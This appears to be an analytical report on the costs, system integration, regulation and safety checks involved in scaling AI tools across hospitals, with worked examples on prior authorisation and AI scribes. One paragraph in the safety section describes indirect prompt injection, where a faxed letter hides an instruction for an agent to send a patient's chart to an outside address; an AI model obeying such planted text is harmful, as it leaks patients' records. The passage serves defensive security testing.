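Caching lowers the bill for repeated text. The AI provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less to read it again. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to process text and store it for five minutes, and then $0.10 per million instead of $2 each time the model reads it again.

In the 25-step case, only 68,000 of the 1,100,000 input tokens are new, and the rest are repeats. Caching cuts the cost of the case from $2.20 to 27 cents. With caching, 100,000 long cases cost about $27,000 and 100,000 short ones cost about $8,000. A long case then costs three and a half times as much as a short one instead of nine times, so the bill is easier to predict as well as smaller.

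But the discount depends on timing. If the agent stops for more than five minutes while a nurse approves its next action, the stored text expires and the hospital pays the storage price on all of it again. If that happened at every step, the 100,000 long cases would cost $275,000, which is more than without caching. Storing the text for an hour would prevent most of these expirations, at about $38,000. Engineers may not notice the problem during a pilot if the nurse is sitting next to them and approves each action quickly.

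Caching can also change which model is the better buy. At list price, GPT-6 Astra costs only 25% more than Claude Fable 5.2. With caching, 100,000 long cases cost about $188,000 on Astra and $89,000 on Fable 5.2, because OpenAI charges five times as much to read Astra's stored text.

Choosing a smaller model saves even more. The technology chief of the insurer Travelers told CIO Dive, a trade news site, that the company sends insurance questions to a model of its own and keeps the most advanced commercial models for broader reasoning and programming. But small models can also have a higher price per token for long prompts. Anthropic charges five times as much per token on Haiku 5.5 once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, a length the example agent would reach at its 42nd step.

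A cheaper model saves money only if staff don't spend too much extra time correcting its work. Suppose a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. Without caching, moving a 25-step case from Sonnet to Haiku saves $2.09, which about two extra minutes of checking would cancel out. With caching on both models, the saving is about 25 cents, or 15 seconds of the nurse's time. For work that a nurse must check anyway, accuracy is usually worth more than a lower token price.

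### What a pilot leaves off the bill

At three minutes a case, checking all 100,000 requests would take 5,000 hours and cost $300,000 at the same rate. That is more than the tokens cost at $2 per million, even for the long cases. The cost of checking is just as uncertain, since cutting the check to one minute would save $200,000, about the difference in cost between 5 steps and 25. In a pilot, volunteers tend to do the checking, and nobody records their time in the project's accounts.

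Training time also grows with the number of doctors. An hour of training for each doctor takes 30 hours in the pilot and 2,000 hours across the health system. The vendor's engineer was on call at no charge during the pilot but can't support ten hospitals for free, so the health system must pay for that support or hire its own staff. It must also pay to connect the tool to each hospital's records, which a pilot can often avoid by having someone copy text across by hand.

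Introductory prices also make pilots look cheaper. Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at half price until 30 November, so a hospital that tested it in November would pay twice as much for the same work in December. Google Cloud's *Data Cloud Agent pricing and free trial* lists a group of data analysis agents as free until 30 September 2026, and then at $3 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A free trial gives the customer no bill from which to estimate later costs, although a team could still record how many tokens it used.

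Google also lets developers use some Gemini models for free, but it uses what they submit to improve its products. That makes the free version unsuitable for patients' records, so a hospital would have to start paying as soon as it switched from made-up records to real ones.

Large companies in other industries report the same kinds of cost. In Google Cloud's *State of AI infrastructure in the agentic era* (2026), the infrastructure survey described earlier, respondents named three main kinds of hidden cost:

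- 81% named operational complexity and engineering overhead, which includes the hours engineers spend patching agents together across systems, and the cost of security and compliance.
- 62% named infrastructure and direct usage, which includes fees for moving data out of a cloud, growing storage, and specialised hardware that sits idle.
- 57% named workforce and talent, meaning the high pay of AI specialists and the cost of training existing staff.

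The survey isn't specific to healthcare, and the percentages are the share of respondents who named each cost, whatever its size. Unsurprisingly, people who run IT departments mention engineering most often. None of the three categories clearly includes the time nurses and doctors spend checking the AI's output, which could be a hospital's largest running cost for AI.

Google calls the second category an "inference tax". According to the survey's executive summary, 62% of leaders are seeing this tax "due to their legacy stacks", meaning older computer systems. But the published question was about hidden costs in general, and the 62% chose an answer that includes direct usage, so a company with new systems and a large token bill could have chosen it too. Later in the same publication, Google uses the phrase instead for the cost per token of running models in a central cloud, which customers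 can reduce by running them on their own premises.

The costs behind the phrase are real. A hospital that keeps its scans with one cloud company and runs its AI with another may pay each time it moves the scans, and that charge won't appear in a pilot that uses a small set of copied files. But we can't tell from the survey how much of the 62% comes from old systems. Bradstock repeats the figure, then immediately recommends Google's own chips as part of the remedy.

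### Falling prices and rising use

One objection is that the problem will solve itself because tokens keep getting cheaper. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1 and charges $8 for its successor, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices have fallen further over several generations. Opus 5.5 costs $4, 73% less than the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.1, which is still listed at $15.

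The objection is strong for a task that stays the same, such as drafting a note after each visit, because the hospital can move to a newer model and pay less for the same notes. It is weaker for agents, because the number of tokens per task can rise faster than the price falls. In the example, going from 5 steps to 25 raises the number of tokens about ninefold, so the price per token would have to drop by 89% to keep the bill level. With the 73% fall from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, the bill would still be 2.4 times as high.

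Tokens per task don't have to rise. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which lowers the cost per task. OpenAI is selling the most expensive model in the table, but its reasoning is sound, and a hospital can test it by running the same 200 cases through two models and comparing the bills. Ambition is harder to control, because an organisation whose agent handles simple requests cheaply will probably want to give it complicated ones next.

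Total spending on AI is rising. The research firm Gartner projected that worldwide spending on AI models and platforms would grow by 63% in 2026, CIO Dive reported in August. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion tokens in twelve months. Parker (2026) reports in *How AI ROI Leaders prioritize investments for real business outcomes* that 97% of the executives in Google's survey on returns planned to invest more in AI.

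These figures cover all industries, and they suggest that cheaper tokens have not led to smaller bills overall. They don't show that AI projects are going over budget, because spending also rises when managers find a tool useful and choose to buy more of it.

Even a steady fall in prices would do little to make running costs predictable. The price per token is the only part of the formula that a hospital can look up, often with notice of when it will change. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of steps, the length of the charts and the share of difficult cases. A hospital may also be slow to benefit from a cheaper model, because it should test the new model on its own cases before switching.

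### The cost controls Google introduced in August 2026

On 26 August, about twelve weeks before the Healthcare Dive article, Google announced cost controls for Gemini Enterprise. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) described them as a response to cost, one of the biggest obstacles to companies' use of AI.

The main change was the option to pay by use with no seat fee, which Google was still rolling out to a limited group of customers. Michael Gerstenhaber, a Google Cloud vice-president, told Axios that this gave companies "a very smooth on-ramp" for finding out how employees use Gemini. It does make a pilot cheaper, but it also moves the risk of heavy use from Google to the customer. To limit that risk, Google added what it calls "hard monthly caps" on each project, according to Kelly (2026), in *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini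 Enterprise*. ("FinOps" is the management of cloud spending.)

Administrators get alerts when a project has spent 50%, 80% and 100% of its budget, Gonzales reports, and can choose whether work then pauses or continues at the usual token price. Another feature flags projects whose spending rises above normal and identifies the three billing items most responsible, according to CFOtech Asia. Google had announced some of this before. In April, McMullin and Gupta (2026), in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*, presented spending caps and an agent that investigates what is driving AI costs. (This is Pravir Gupta, a different person from the healthcare director.)

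With a spending cap, a health system knows its maximum bill but not how much work will get done. Suppose it budgets $2,000 a month for its prior authorisation agent, enough for 100,000 short cases a year. If a fifth of the cases are long and there is no caching, the money runs out on about the twelfth day of the month. The remaining requests go back to staff who may have been assigned other work, or patients wait for them to be processed. A cap is much safer on a tool that summarises old records for research than on one that people depend on every day. Gonzales advises companies to test what happens at the limit before they commit.

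Google also promotes a calculator for estimating costs in advance. It can help a hospital compare models and payment plans, but any estimate is only as accurate as the customer's guess about usage, which is hard to predict for an agent. The team can base that guess on a pilot if it logs the tokens used in each case and deliberately includes difficult cases.

The August announcement included two discounts. One, which Google said was coming soon, takes up to 50% off tasks that can wait until off-peak hours. The other, a savings plan, takes 10% off token costs for a one-year commitment and 20% for three years. Gonzales notes that customers can't normally cancel or change the commitment, and that they lose whatever they don't use. A hospital on the three-year plan that used less than 80% of what it had committed to would pay more than it would have without the plan.

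None of this is a strong reason to choose Google over its rivals, since Anthropic and OpenAI also let customers set monthly spending limits, as Axios reports. The savings plan best suits a hospital that has had a tool in production for about a year and knows its monthly use. Even then, three years is a long commitment when prices are falling, because by the third year the same work might cost far less than the agreed sum.

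## Why connecting AI to hospital systems is difficult

Hospitals keep each patient's information in several computer systems, often from different vendors. An AI tool needs a working link to each system it uses, permission to access that system, and someone to repair the link when it breaks. In a pilot, staff can do much of this work by hand, so a hospital may not find out how hard the connections are until it tries to scale the tool. This difficulty probably explains a good part of Google's finding that nearly 60% of healthcare executives had faced integration and deployment challenges.

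Prior authorisation is a useful example because each request has to pass from a provider's systems to a payer's. According to AMA figures that Gioino cites, the average American doctor's practice completes about 40 requests a week per doctor. These take around 13 hours of doctors' and staff time, or about 20 minutes per request.

### One request in a pilot

Suppose a doctor in the imaginary health system orders an MRI of a patient's lower back, but the patient's payer covers the scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. In the pilot, an AI agent and a nurse handle the request together.

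| Step | System involved | What happens in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the chart | EHR | The nurse opens the chart and copies out the relevant notes |
| 2. Read scanned documents | Document archive | The nurse picks out the physiotherapist's letter and the agent reads it |
| 3. Match the payer's policy | Payer's policy library | The agent uses one payer's policy, which an engineer has loaded |
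| 4. Draft the request | Language model | The agent writes the draft |
| 5. Get a person's approval | Staff task list | The nurse reads the draft on the engineer's screen |
| 6. Submit the request | Payer's website | The nurse pastes in the text |
| 7. Write the result back | EHR and scheduling system | The nurse types in the approval number |

The AI helps with steps 2 to 4, but the nurse transfers the data by hand in place of almost every connection between systems. If the drafts are good and the payer approves most of the requests, the pilot counts as a success, even though the health system has learned very little about whether its systems can exchange the data without the nurse.

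### The same request in production

In production, the agent handles requests from ten hospitals to dozens of payers. It first has to find the right chart in the EHR. The patient may have one chart at the hospital that ordered the scan and another, under a former surname, at the hospital where she had physiotherapy. If the agent misses the second chart, it will conclude that she never had physiotherapy. Doctors have the same problem. John D'Angelo, an emergency doctor who now runs Northwell, told Gioino that when a patient's records were somewhere else, "I'm either playing detective or I just have to assume."

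The physiotherapist's letter may exist only as a fax that a clerk scanned into the document archive. The software that converts the scan to text can misread a date or skip a faint second page. The clerk may also have filed the letter under "miscellaneous", which the agent doesn't search.

Next, the agent needs the payer's current policy for this patient's plan. If it uses last year's policy, it may write a convincing request that addresses the wrong criteria. The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI) is an industry body that advises the US government. In its early 2025 survey, payers listed digitising their own prior authorisation policies among their top three challenges.

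Drafting is probably the easiest step to scale, because it needs no new connection once the agent has the facts. A prior authorization request typically needs the reason for the treatment, accurate diagnosis codes, earlier treatments, a case for medical necessity and supporting evidence, according to *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*. But if the treatment history is missing, a language model can write a fluent letter that hides the gap.

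The draft then has to reach the right person at the right time. In the pilot the nurse was sitting there, but in production the draft should appear in the task list that staff already use, and go to somebody else when the nurse is on holiday. Even a short delay can matter. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reports that results from a fracture detection tool took about eight minutes on average to reach emergency staff, with a range of 6 to 23 minutes, and that staff had to close and reopen the image to see them. By then a doctor might already have made the decision or asked a senior colleague.

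Some payers take prior authorisation requests through a website, others by fax or phone. An agent that fills in web forms can fail when the payer redesigns a page. If the connection drops as the agent submits a form, it may get no confirmation that the request went through, and could send it twice or not at all. Some of the work also involves talking to people. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, lists prior authorisation among the areas where agents have worked best, but warns that an agent that only fills in forms misses the "relational work".

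Finally, someone has to record the payer's answer in the EHR and update the scheduling system. Google's new product, Gemini for healthcare, can read patients' records but can't change them yet, Gioino reports, so a doctor or nurse makes any updates. If nobody does, the scheduling clerk is left waiting to book a scan the payer has already approved. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of AI for clinical decisions, describes an extreme case from a Canadian emergency department. The AI tool there exchanged data so poorly with other systems that staff had to print its results and hand them to doctors, which didn't always happen.

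Small failure rates add up over seven steps. If each step works 98% of the time, and failures at one step don't affect the others, all seven work for 0.98⁷, or about 87%, of requests. In a pilot of 200 requests, staff would have to step in on about 26, and the nurse might hardly notice. With 100,000 requests a year, they would have to step in on about 13,000. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 4,000 hours of work, compared with about 33,000 hours for doing every request by hand. An imperfect agent can therefore be well worth having, provided that staff can tell which requests have failed. An agent that stops when it can't find a chart is much safer than one that carries on without it.

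### What FHIR standardises and what it leaves open

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards organisation HL7, is a common format for exchanging health data. It divides a record into resources, such as a patient, a diagnosis, a prescription or a laboratory result, and specifies where each piece of information goes. It also defines how one program retrieves resources from another through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the other program can answer. An agent can request a patient's laboratory results since June, and any EHR that supports this part of FHIR should return them in the same layout.

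US regulations finalised in 2020 made FHIR the standard for outside programs' access to certified EHRs, and gave vendors until 2022 to provide the interfaces. Barker, Maisel and colleagues surveyed 141 companies in 2022 for *A national survey of digital health company experiences* (2024). They found that 73% had used a standards-based interface in production, and that such interfaces took less effort on average to set up and maintain than vendors' proprietary ones. But 57% used both kinds. Companies complained about the standard interfaces' high fees, lack of realistic test data and missing types of data. The survey is old, and only 20% of the companies contacted took part. It may also make integration look too easy, because most of the companies on the contact list came from public galleries of apps that already worked with an EHR.

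FHIR does not define what local codes mean. In the field that identifies a laboratory test, one hospital may use an international code for haemoglobin, while another uses "HGB2", a code its own laboratory made up. Both can send correctly formed FHIR, but someone has to build and maintain a table that translates HGB2. Without that table, an agent searching for haemoglobin gets an empty answer and no error message, so it may report that the patient never had the test.

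Free text is harder because FHIR can carry the physiotherapist's letter as an attached file, but doesn't turn the six weeks of treatment mentioned in it into data that software can check against a policy. Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in Essen, Germany, in what they call a proof-of-concept study, *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*. Language models are an obvious choice for extracting such data, but once a model has entered "six weeks" in a data field, the next program can't check whether the number came from the letter or was a guess.

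FHIR also defines how a program can write to a record, but EHR vendors and hospitals decide which changes to allow. They have good reason to be cautious, because a wrong entry can mislead doctors for years. An agent may therefore have excellent access for steps 1 to 3 and none for step 7.

Even hospitals with the same EHR product set it up differently. One may record physiotherapy as a referral and another as a type of appointment. A single hospital can avoid this problem by building a tool for its own setup. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, put an AI assistant inside Epic at a European university hospital, running the model on the hospital's own computers. In a one-month pilot, 64% of the 28 doctors used it daily, mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. The pilot shows that a hospital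 can connect a modern language model to its EHR and get doctors to use it, but not how much of the work a second hospital would have to repeat.

### US rules on electronic prior authorisation

American regulators are now applying FHIR to prior authorisation. The main rule comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest federal health insurance programmes. According to CMS (2024), payers generally have until 1 January 2027 to build the interfaces, though dates vary by type of payer. The rule covers Medicare Advantage (private plans for people in the federal programme for older and disabled Americans), Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. It doesn't cover plans that employers provide.

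The table draws on CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization*, an overview of the final and proposed rules.

| Rule | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Final, 2024 | Payers decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within 7 days, and give a reason for each denial | 2026 |
| Final, 2024 | Payers offer a FHIR interface for prior authorisation, except for drugs | 2027 |
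| Final, 2025 | Three new certification criteria for health software that uses such interfaces | Released August 2025 |
| Proposed, April 2026 | Payers add drugs covered under a medical benefit to the interface | October 2027 |
| Proposed, April 2026 | Hospitals earn bonus points for reporting electronic prior authorisation, which then becomes a required measure | 2027, then 2028 |

The April 2026 proposal on drugs would also replace an older format with FHIR as the legal standard for electronic prior authorisation of items and services. This part would apply to all providers, payers and clearinghouses (companies that pass data between the two) that exchange such requests electronically (CMS, 2026), so it would reach far beyond the health plans covered by the 2024 rule.

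Three FHIR guides each cover one step of the approval process. For the back scan, the first would let the EHR check with the payer whether the scan needs approval. The second would let it retrieve the payer's questions and required documents, and the third would let it send the request and receive the answer. *Epic Launches Coverage Requirements Discovery API* (Pennic, 2026) reported in August that Epic was introducing the first with a few health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, and several major payers.

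If these interfaces work, an agent will no longer have to interpret a policy document in step 3 or click through a website in step 6. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 will remain difficult. Even when the payer sends its questionnaire in perfect FHIR, for example, the agent may still have to search a scanned letter to find out whether the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy.

Only 1 in 10 payers in WEDI's latest survey had completely prepared for the rule, and 17% had yet to start on the interfaces, according to TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were at least halfway. Many had trouble connecting to other systems and adapting their own ways of working. The project had cost more than expected for 62% of payers, and none reported that it had cost less. These results give some independent support to Google's point about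 unpredictable costs, although they cover the cost of building interfaces, with or without AI.

The trend is less clear than the individual surveys suggest. The share of payers that hadn't started fell from 43% in early 2025 to 10% in February 2026, then apparently rose to 17% in November. Payers can't go back to not having started, so the rise must come from differences in who answered. The February survey, which WEDI (2026) presented as evidence of progress, had only 86 responses, according to Becker's *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs*. Payers gave 52% of those responses, so the 10% represents four or five payers.

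The 2024 rule requires only payers to build the interfaces by the January deadline, although Becker's writes that providers must meet it. A fifth of providers in the November survey hadn't started, and 7% had no plans to. A payer's interface is of little use to a hospital whose EHR can't connect to it.

On 12 November, CMS and the federal office for health IT invited organisations to test the whole electronic prior authorisation process in realistic conditions (Landi, 2026, *ONC, CMS move electronic prior authorization into real-world testing*). The testing takes 10 to 12 weeks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*). Even organisations that started that day would not finish until 21 January, so some may still be testing after the deadline.

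Block (2026) argues in *From API Connectivity to Workflow* that an interface can pass every technical test and still leave care teams worse off. That could easily happen if, for example, a payer's system asked for another document and the request went to a queue that nobody at the hospital checked. Sohail (2026) says in *January 1 Won’t End Prior Authorization Work in Your Office* that websites, faxes and phone calls will also continue after 1 January. He co-founded a company that sells to medical practices, so he has an interest in the problem persisting, but the readiness figures support his claim. For some years, an agent will probably have to handle both the new interfaces and the old channels.

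### Why the number of connections grows so fast

If a health system links each AI tool directly to every system that tool uses, m tools and k systems need up to m × k connections. A shared software layer that each tool and each system connects to once requires m + k connections.

- One tool and three systems need 3 direct connections, or 4 through a shared layer.
- Five tools and 12 systems need 60, or 17.
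- Twenty tools and 12 systems need 240, or 32.

Building direct links is a sensible choice for a pilot team because connecting a single tool through the shared layer would take more work. But with 12 systems, each later tool needs up to 12 more direct links, instead of one link to the layer. Replacing the EHR also means rebuilding a direct link for every tool that uses it.

The number of systems can also be larger than it looks. If each of ten hospitals has its own EHR setup, document archive and scheduling system, k is 30 before counting any payers' systems. Companies that sell AI tools have the same problem. In the survey by Barker and colleagues, 78% of them had integrations completed or under way with two or more EHR products.

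In practice, m × k is an upper limit. A model that predicts sepsis doesn't need a connection to a payer's website, and many AI tools are built into the EHR and need no separate link. Connections also differ in difficulty, and the tenth link to the same EHR product should be much easier to build than the first.

If every tool and system supports FHIR, developers need to write only m + k pieces of connecting software, one for each. But the hospital still has to set up, secure and test a live link between each tool and every system the tool uses. A shared layer reduces the number of live links as well.

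The layer doesn't remove the work at each system, though. Someone still has to translate HGB2, but once per laboratory system instead of once per tool. A fault in the layer can stop every tool at once, and the hospital comes to depend on whoever runs it, whether its own IT department, its EHR vendor or a company such as Google. Common standards for the agents could reduce that dependence. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, recommends combining FHIR with shared protocols for communication between agents and tools, so that a hospital can swap one agent for another. The review also notes that model accuracy rarely holds back early adopters.

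### Integration in Google's infrastructure survey

Google's infrastructure survey gives some support to this account. When asked about the most significant gaps in their infrastructure for AI agents, 43% of respondents named difficulty integrating with older ("legacy") APIs and data sources. The other two gaps Google Cloud reports were a lack of specialised databases (36%) and insufficient security for access to several systems (35%). The security gap is partly a connection problem too, because an agent that works across an EHR, an archive and a payer's website needs safe access to all three.

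The 43% comes from a survey of large companies in all industries. Google's examples of hard-to-connect systems are programs for managing business operations and customer relations. Hospitals may well have more trouble than the average company because they run so many specialised systems, but the survey can't show this.

The better-known figure, that 83% of organisations need upgrades, is weaker evidence because only 41% need major rebuilding work. Google nevertheless writes that agents "hit a speed ceiling" at all 83%. The question was also about a demanding kind of AI, with "persistent, stateful, long-running processes", so an organisation could need upgrades for that and still run an AI scribe without trouble.

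The most relevant group is the 16% whose systems can support a first pilot but who aren't fully confident about production, because Google describes the same gap between pilot and production in healthcare.

SiliconANGLE's *What to expect during theCUBE’s coverage of Google Cloud at HIMSS26* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In it, analyst Paul Nashawaty says more than 70% of organisations call data integration and quality the primary barrier to AI in production. Google Cloud sponsored the coverage, and the article doesn't say how many organisations were asked or how the question was worded. The figure also combines two problems, since a hospital's systems can be well connected but contain bad data.

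### What happened when tools moved to many sites

The most useful evidence on scaling comes from England, where a national programme gave £21 million to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. It covered 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, in 12 regional networks. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied ten of the networks through interviews, observations and documents.

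The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the AI tools in December. They were in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024, and at 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

Technical integration caused only part of the delay. In the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, contracts were four to ten months late. Suppliers that lost bids disputed the decisions, and networks had no authority to sign for their trusts. After signing, the trusts took two to nine months to start using the tools, instead of the planned one month. They had to connect the AI to their image storage and radiology workflow systems, but also train staff and complete safety and data protection checks.

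Differences between sites mattered. All trusts in a network had to use the same tool, yet in one network the starting dates ran from July to December 2024. Some of that spread may have been deliberate, because a cautious manager would stagger the launches. Members of the panels that chose the tools also complained that suppliers' integration plans didn't match the local IT systems described in the specifications. Some suggested a demonstration on the trust's own systems, which would have exposed the mismatch before anyone signed a contract.

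Projects without AI can face these delays too. *Integration and evaluation of implementation strategies to improve guideline-concordant bladder cancer surveillance* describes one such project at four urology clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Changes to the EHR took about three months at two clinics and more than six at the other two. At one of the slow clinics, the local team wanted to adapt a draft template before using it. At the other, the project team had trouble working with the EHR team. Better software interfaces would probably not have helped much with either delay.

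## What must be checked before wide use

A hospital can run a small AI pilot with mostly informal checks. The thirty volunteers trying the scribe know that it makes mistakes, so they read its drafts closely, and an engineer hears about problems the same day. With 2,000 doctors, many of whom never asked for the tool, the hospital needs formal tests, clear responsibilities and permanent monitoring. This work can delay a tool for months, even if it is cheap to run and already connected to every system.

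### The work a pilot can postpone

| Check | Who does it | What they measure | What should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on local patients | Doctors and nurses who will use the tool, with data analysts | Serious errors and omissions on the hospital's own records, overall and by patient group | More errors than a limit agreed beforehand, or far more in one group |
| Privacy and security review | Privacy officer, security team and lawyers | Which data leave the hospital, who can read them, and whether an attacker could manipulate the tool | No contract covering patients' data, or a test attack that succeeds |
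| Assigning responsibility | Chief medical officer, lawyers and the vendor | Whether each kind of error has someone to correct it and someone to pay for any harm | Nobody has the authority to switch the tool off |
| Training staff | Department heads and trainers | How many planted errors staff find in sample drafts | Staff miss too many serious errors |
| Monitoring after launch | Quality and safety department | Errors in sampled output, doctors' edits, complaints and incidents | Errors rise above the limit, or the vendor changes the model without notice |

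A tool that works well elsewhere can fail on a hospital's own patients. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on patients at their own hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Hundreds of hospitals were already using that version, which Epic has since revised.

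A good average can also hide a problem in a small group. If 40 of 1,000 test notes come from visits with an interpreter, and none of the 40 has a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for such visits could plausibly be as high as 7%.

Agents need a tougher security test than scribes because they act on what they read. Google Cloud warns of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent processes. For example, someone could fax the hospital a letter with a hidden instruction for the prior authorisation agent to send the patient's chart to an outside address. A nurse would ignore that instruction, and the security team has to test whether the agent would too. In a pilot where the nurse picks out the documents herself, the agent may never encounter such a letter.

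A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is generally responsible for its contents. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent files a hundred requests before anyone reviews them. The hospital and the vendor should settle in the contract who pays if such an agent causes harm. The hospital also needs someone who can switch the agent off at any hour without committee approval.

Monitoring for serious errors requires large samples. Suppose 0.5% of notes contain a serious error and the hospital wants to know if that rate has doubled. If staff check 200 notes a month, they will find about one error before the change and two after it, which could easily be chance. If they check 5,000, they will find about 25 before and 50 after, a clear difference, but at three minutes a note this takes 250 hours every month. Tracking how heavily doctors edit the drafts takes much less work and may give an early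 warning, but few edits can also mean that doctors have stopped reading carefully.

Staff incident reports also help if the form includes a question about whether AI played a part. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when an AI tool for the public gives harmful health guidance, no record of the harm exists outside the company's platform. A hospital that doesn't record which incidents involved AI would have a similar problem.

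### Why rare errors matter more at scale

If 0.5% of notes contain a serious error, such as a drug the patient doesn't take, a pilot of 1,000 notes will have 5 errors and a million notes will have 5,000. One doctor can phone five patients in an afternoon, but correcting 5,000 records is a large project. If the health system's 2,000 doctors each write ten notes a day, they will reach a million in 50 working days.

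A pilot can miss rare errors. If an error occurs once in 5,000 notes, a 1,000-note pilot has an 82% chance of containing none (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). A million notes would contain about 200 such errors.

Software errors also tend to repeat. A tired doctor may write down the wrong dose once, but an AI scribe that transcribes a drug's name incorrectly may repeat the error at all ten hospitals until someone spots the pattern.

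### The limits of human review

The usual safeguard is to have a doctor or nurse approve everything the AI produces. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that even advanced language models fell short on key measures of medical safety, and concludes that patient care needs human oversight before AI spreads widely. This is sensible for now, but oversight removes only some of the errors and uses up some of the time the AI saves.

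If reviewers catch 90% of the 5,000 serious errors, 500 stay in patients' records. If the scribe saves three minutes of writing per note, a one-minute check cuts the saving to two minutes, and a three-minute check eliminates it. A hospital that assumes careful review when it estimates safety but quick review when it estimates savings is counting some of the minutes spent on review as minutes saved.

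Attention is another problem. A doctor who reviews ten notes a day, with an error rate of 0.5%, comes across a serious error about once every 20 working days, and it is hard to read carefully for a month to find one mistake. A more accurate tool may make careful reading even harder. Suppose the error rate falls to 0.1%, but reviewers get used to good drafts and catch only half of the errors instead of 90%. A million notes would then contain 1,000 serious errors, and 500 would get through, as many as before.

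Reviewers also find it easier to spot a wrong statement than a missing one. The nurse would have to search the charts herself to notice that the prior authorisation agent had overlooked physiotherapy at another hospital, and the agent is supposed to save her that work.

### High test scores and readiness for use

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. The system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

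*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a final diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only the findings requested. If the file has no result for a test, this model invents a plausible one. A third model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same care as the true diagnosis.

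This test is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, but the simulated patients are unusually cooperative. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about it before ordering any tests, got a truthful answer, and reached the right diagnosis at an estimated cost of $795. The same kind of model without Microsoft's system reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser or been too confused to answer.

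None of the patients in the earlier version were healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system reports a disease that isn't there. Whether the system is usable in an ordinary clinic could depend on that rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients with a certain symptom have a serious disease, and a system detects 83 of them. If it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 9,900, it will send 495 people for tests they don't need, about six for every patient it correctly identifies.

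Google's study concerns a different kind of tool, a personal health agent that advises the public. Diaz (2026) reports in the *Nature* article *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that the agent did better than Google's ordinary Gemini model on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes what appears to be the same system. That system has one part that analyses data from wearable devices, another that answers medical questions using the user's records, and a third that coaches the user towards health goals.

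The agent could do better than Gemini and still be unsafe to use alone. A hospital also can't tell from the 17% rate how many of the gaps could hurt someone, because a missing reminder to see a doctor may be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another. If the rate were the same in wide use, 100,000 summaries would include 17,000 with a gap, and most of the people reading them would have no medical training.

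Neither study shows whether patients get better care, whether staff notice the system's mistakes, or how well it works with a hospital's incomplete records. Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, EconoTimes reports. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

How good AI looks also depends on what researchers measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 language models by the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the other diseases a doctor should consider. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) cite a benchmark of 100 clinical cases in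 which models' advice could have caused severe harm 8.9% to 24.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and OpenAI has since replaced it with stronger models.

A strong model doesn't necessarily make doctors better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the evidence as mixed. In one randomised study it cites, GPT-4 did well on its own, but doctors with access to it showed no statistically significant advantage in reasoning over doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 is now very old, but a hospital should still test its staff and the tool together, since that is how it will use them.

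Google has gone further towards real use with AMIE, a chatbot that takes patients' medical histories. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes how Google first tested AMIE's diagnostic reasoning, then compared it with primary care doctors in conversations with patient actors, and then tried it with real patients at one medical centre. A nationwide randomised study comes next.

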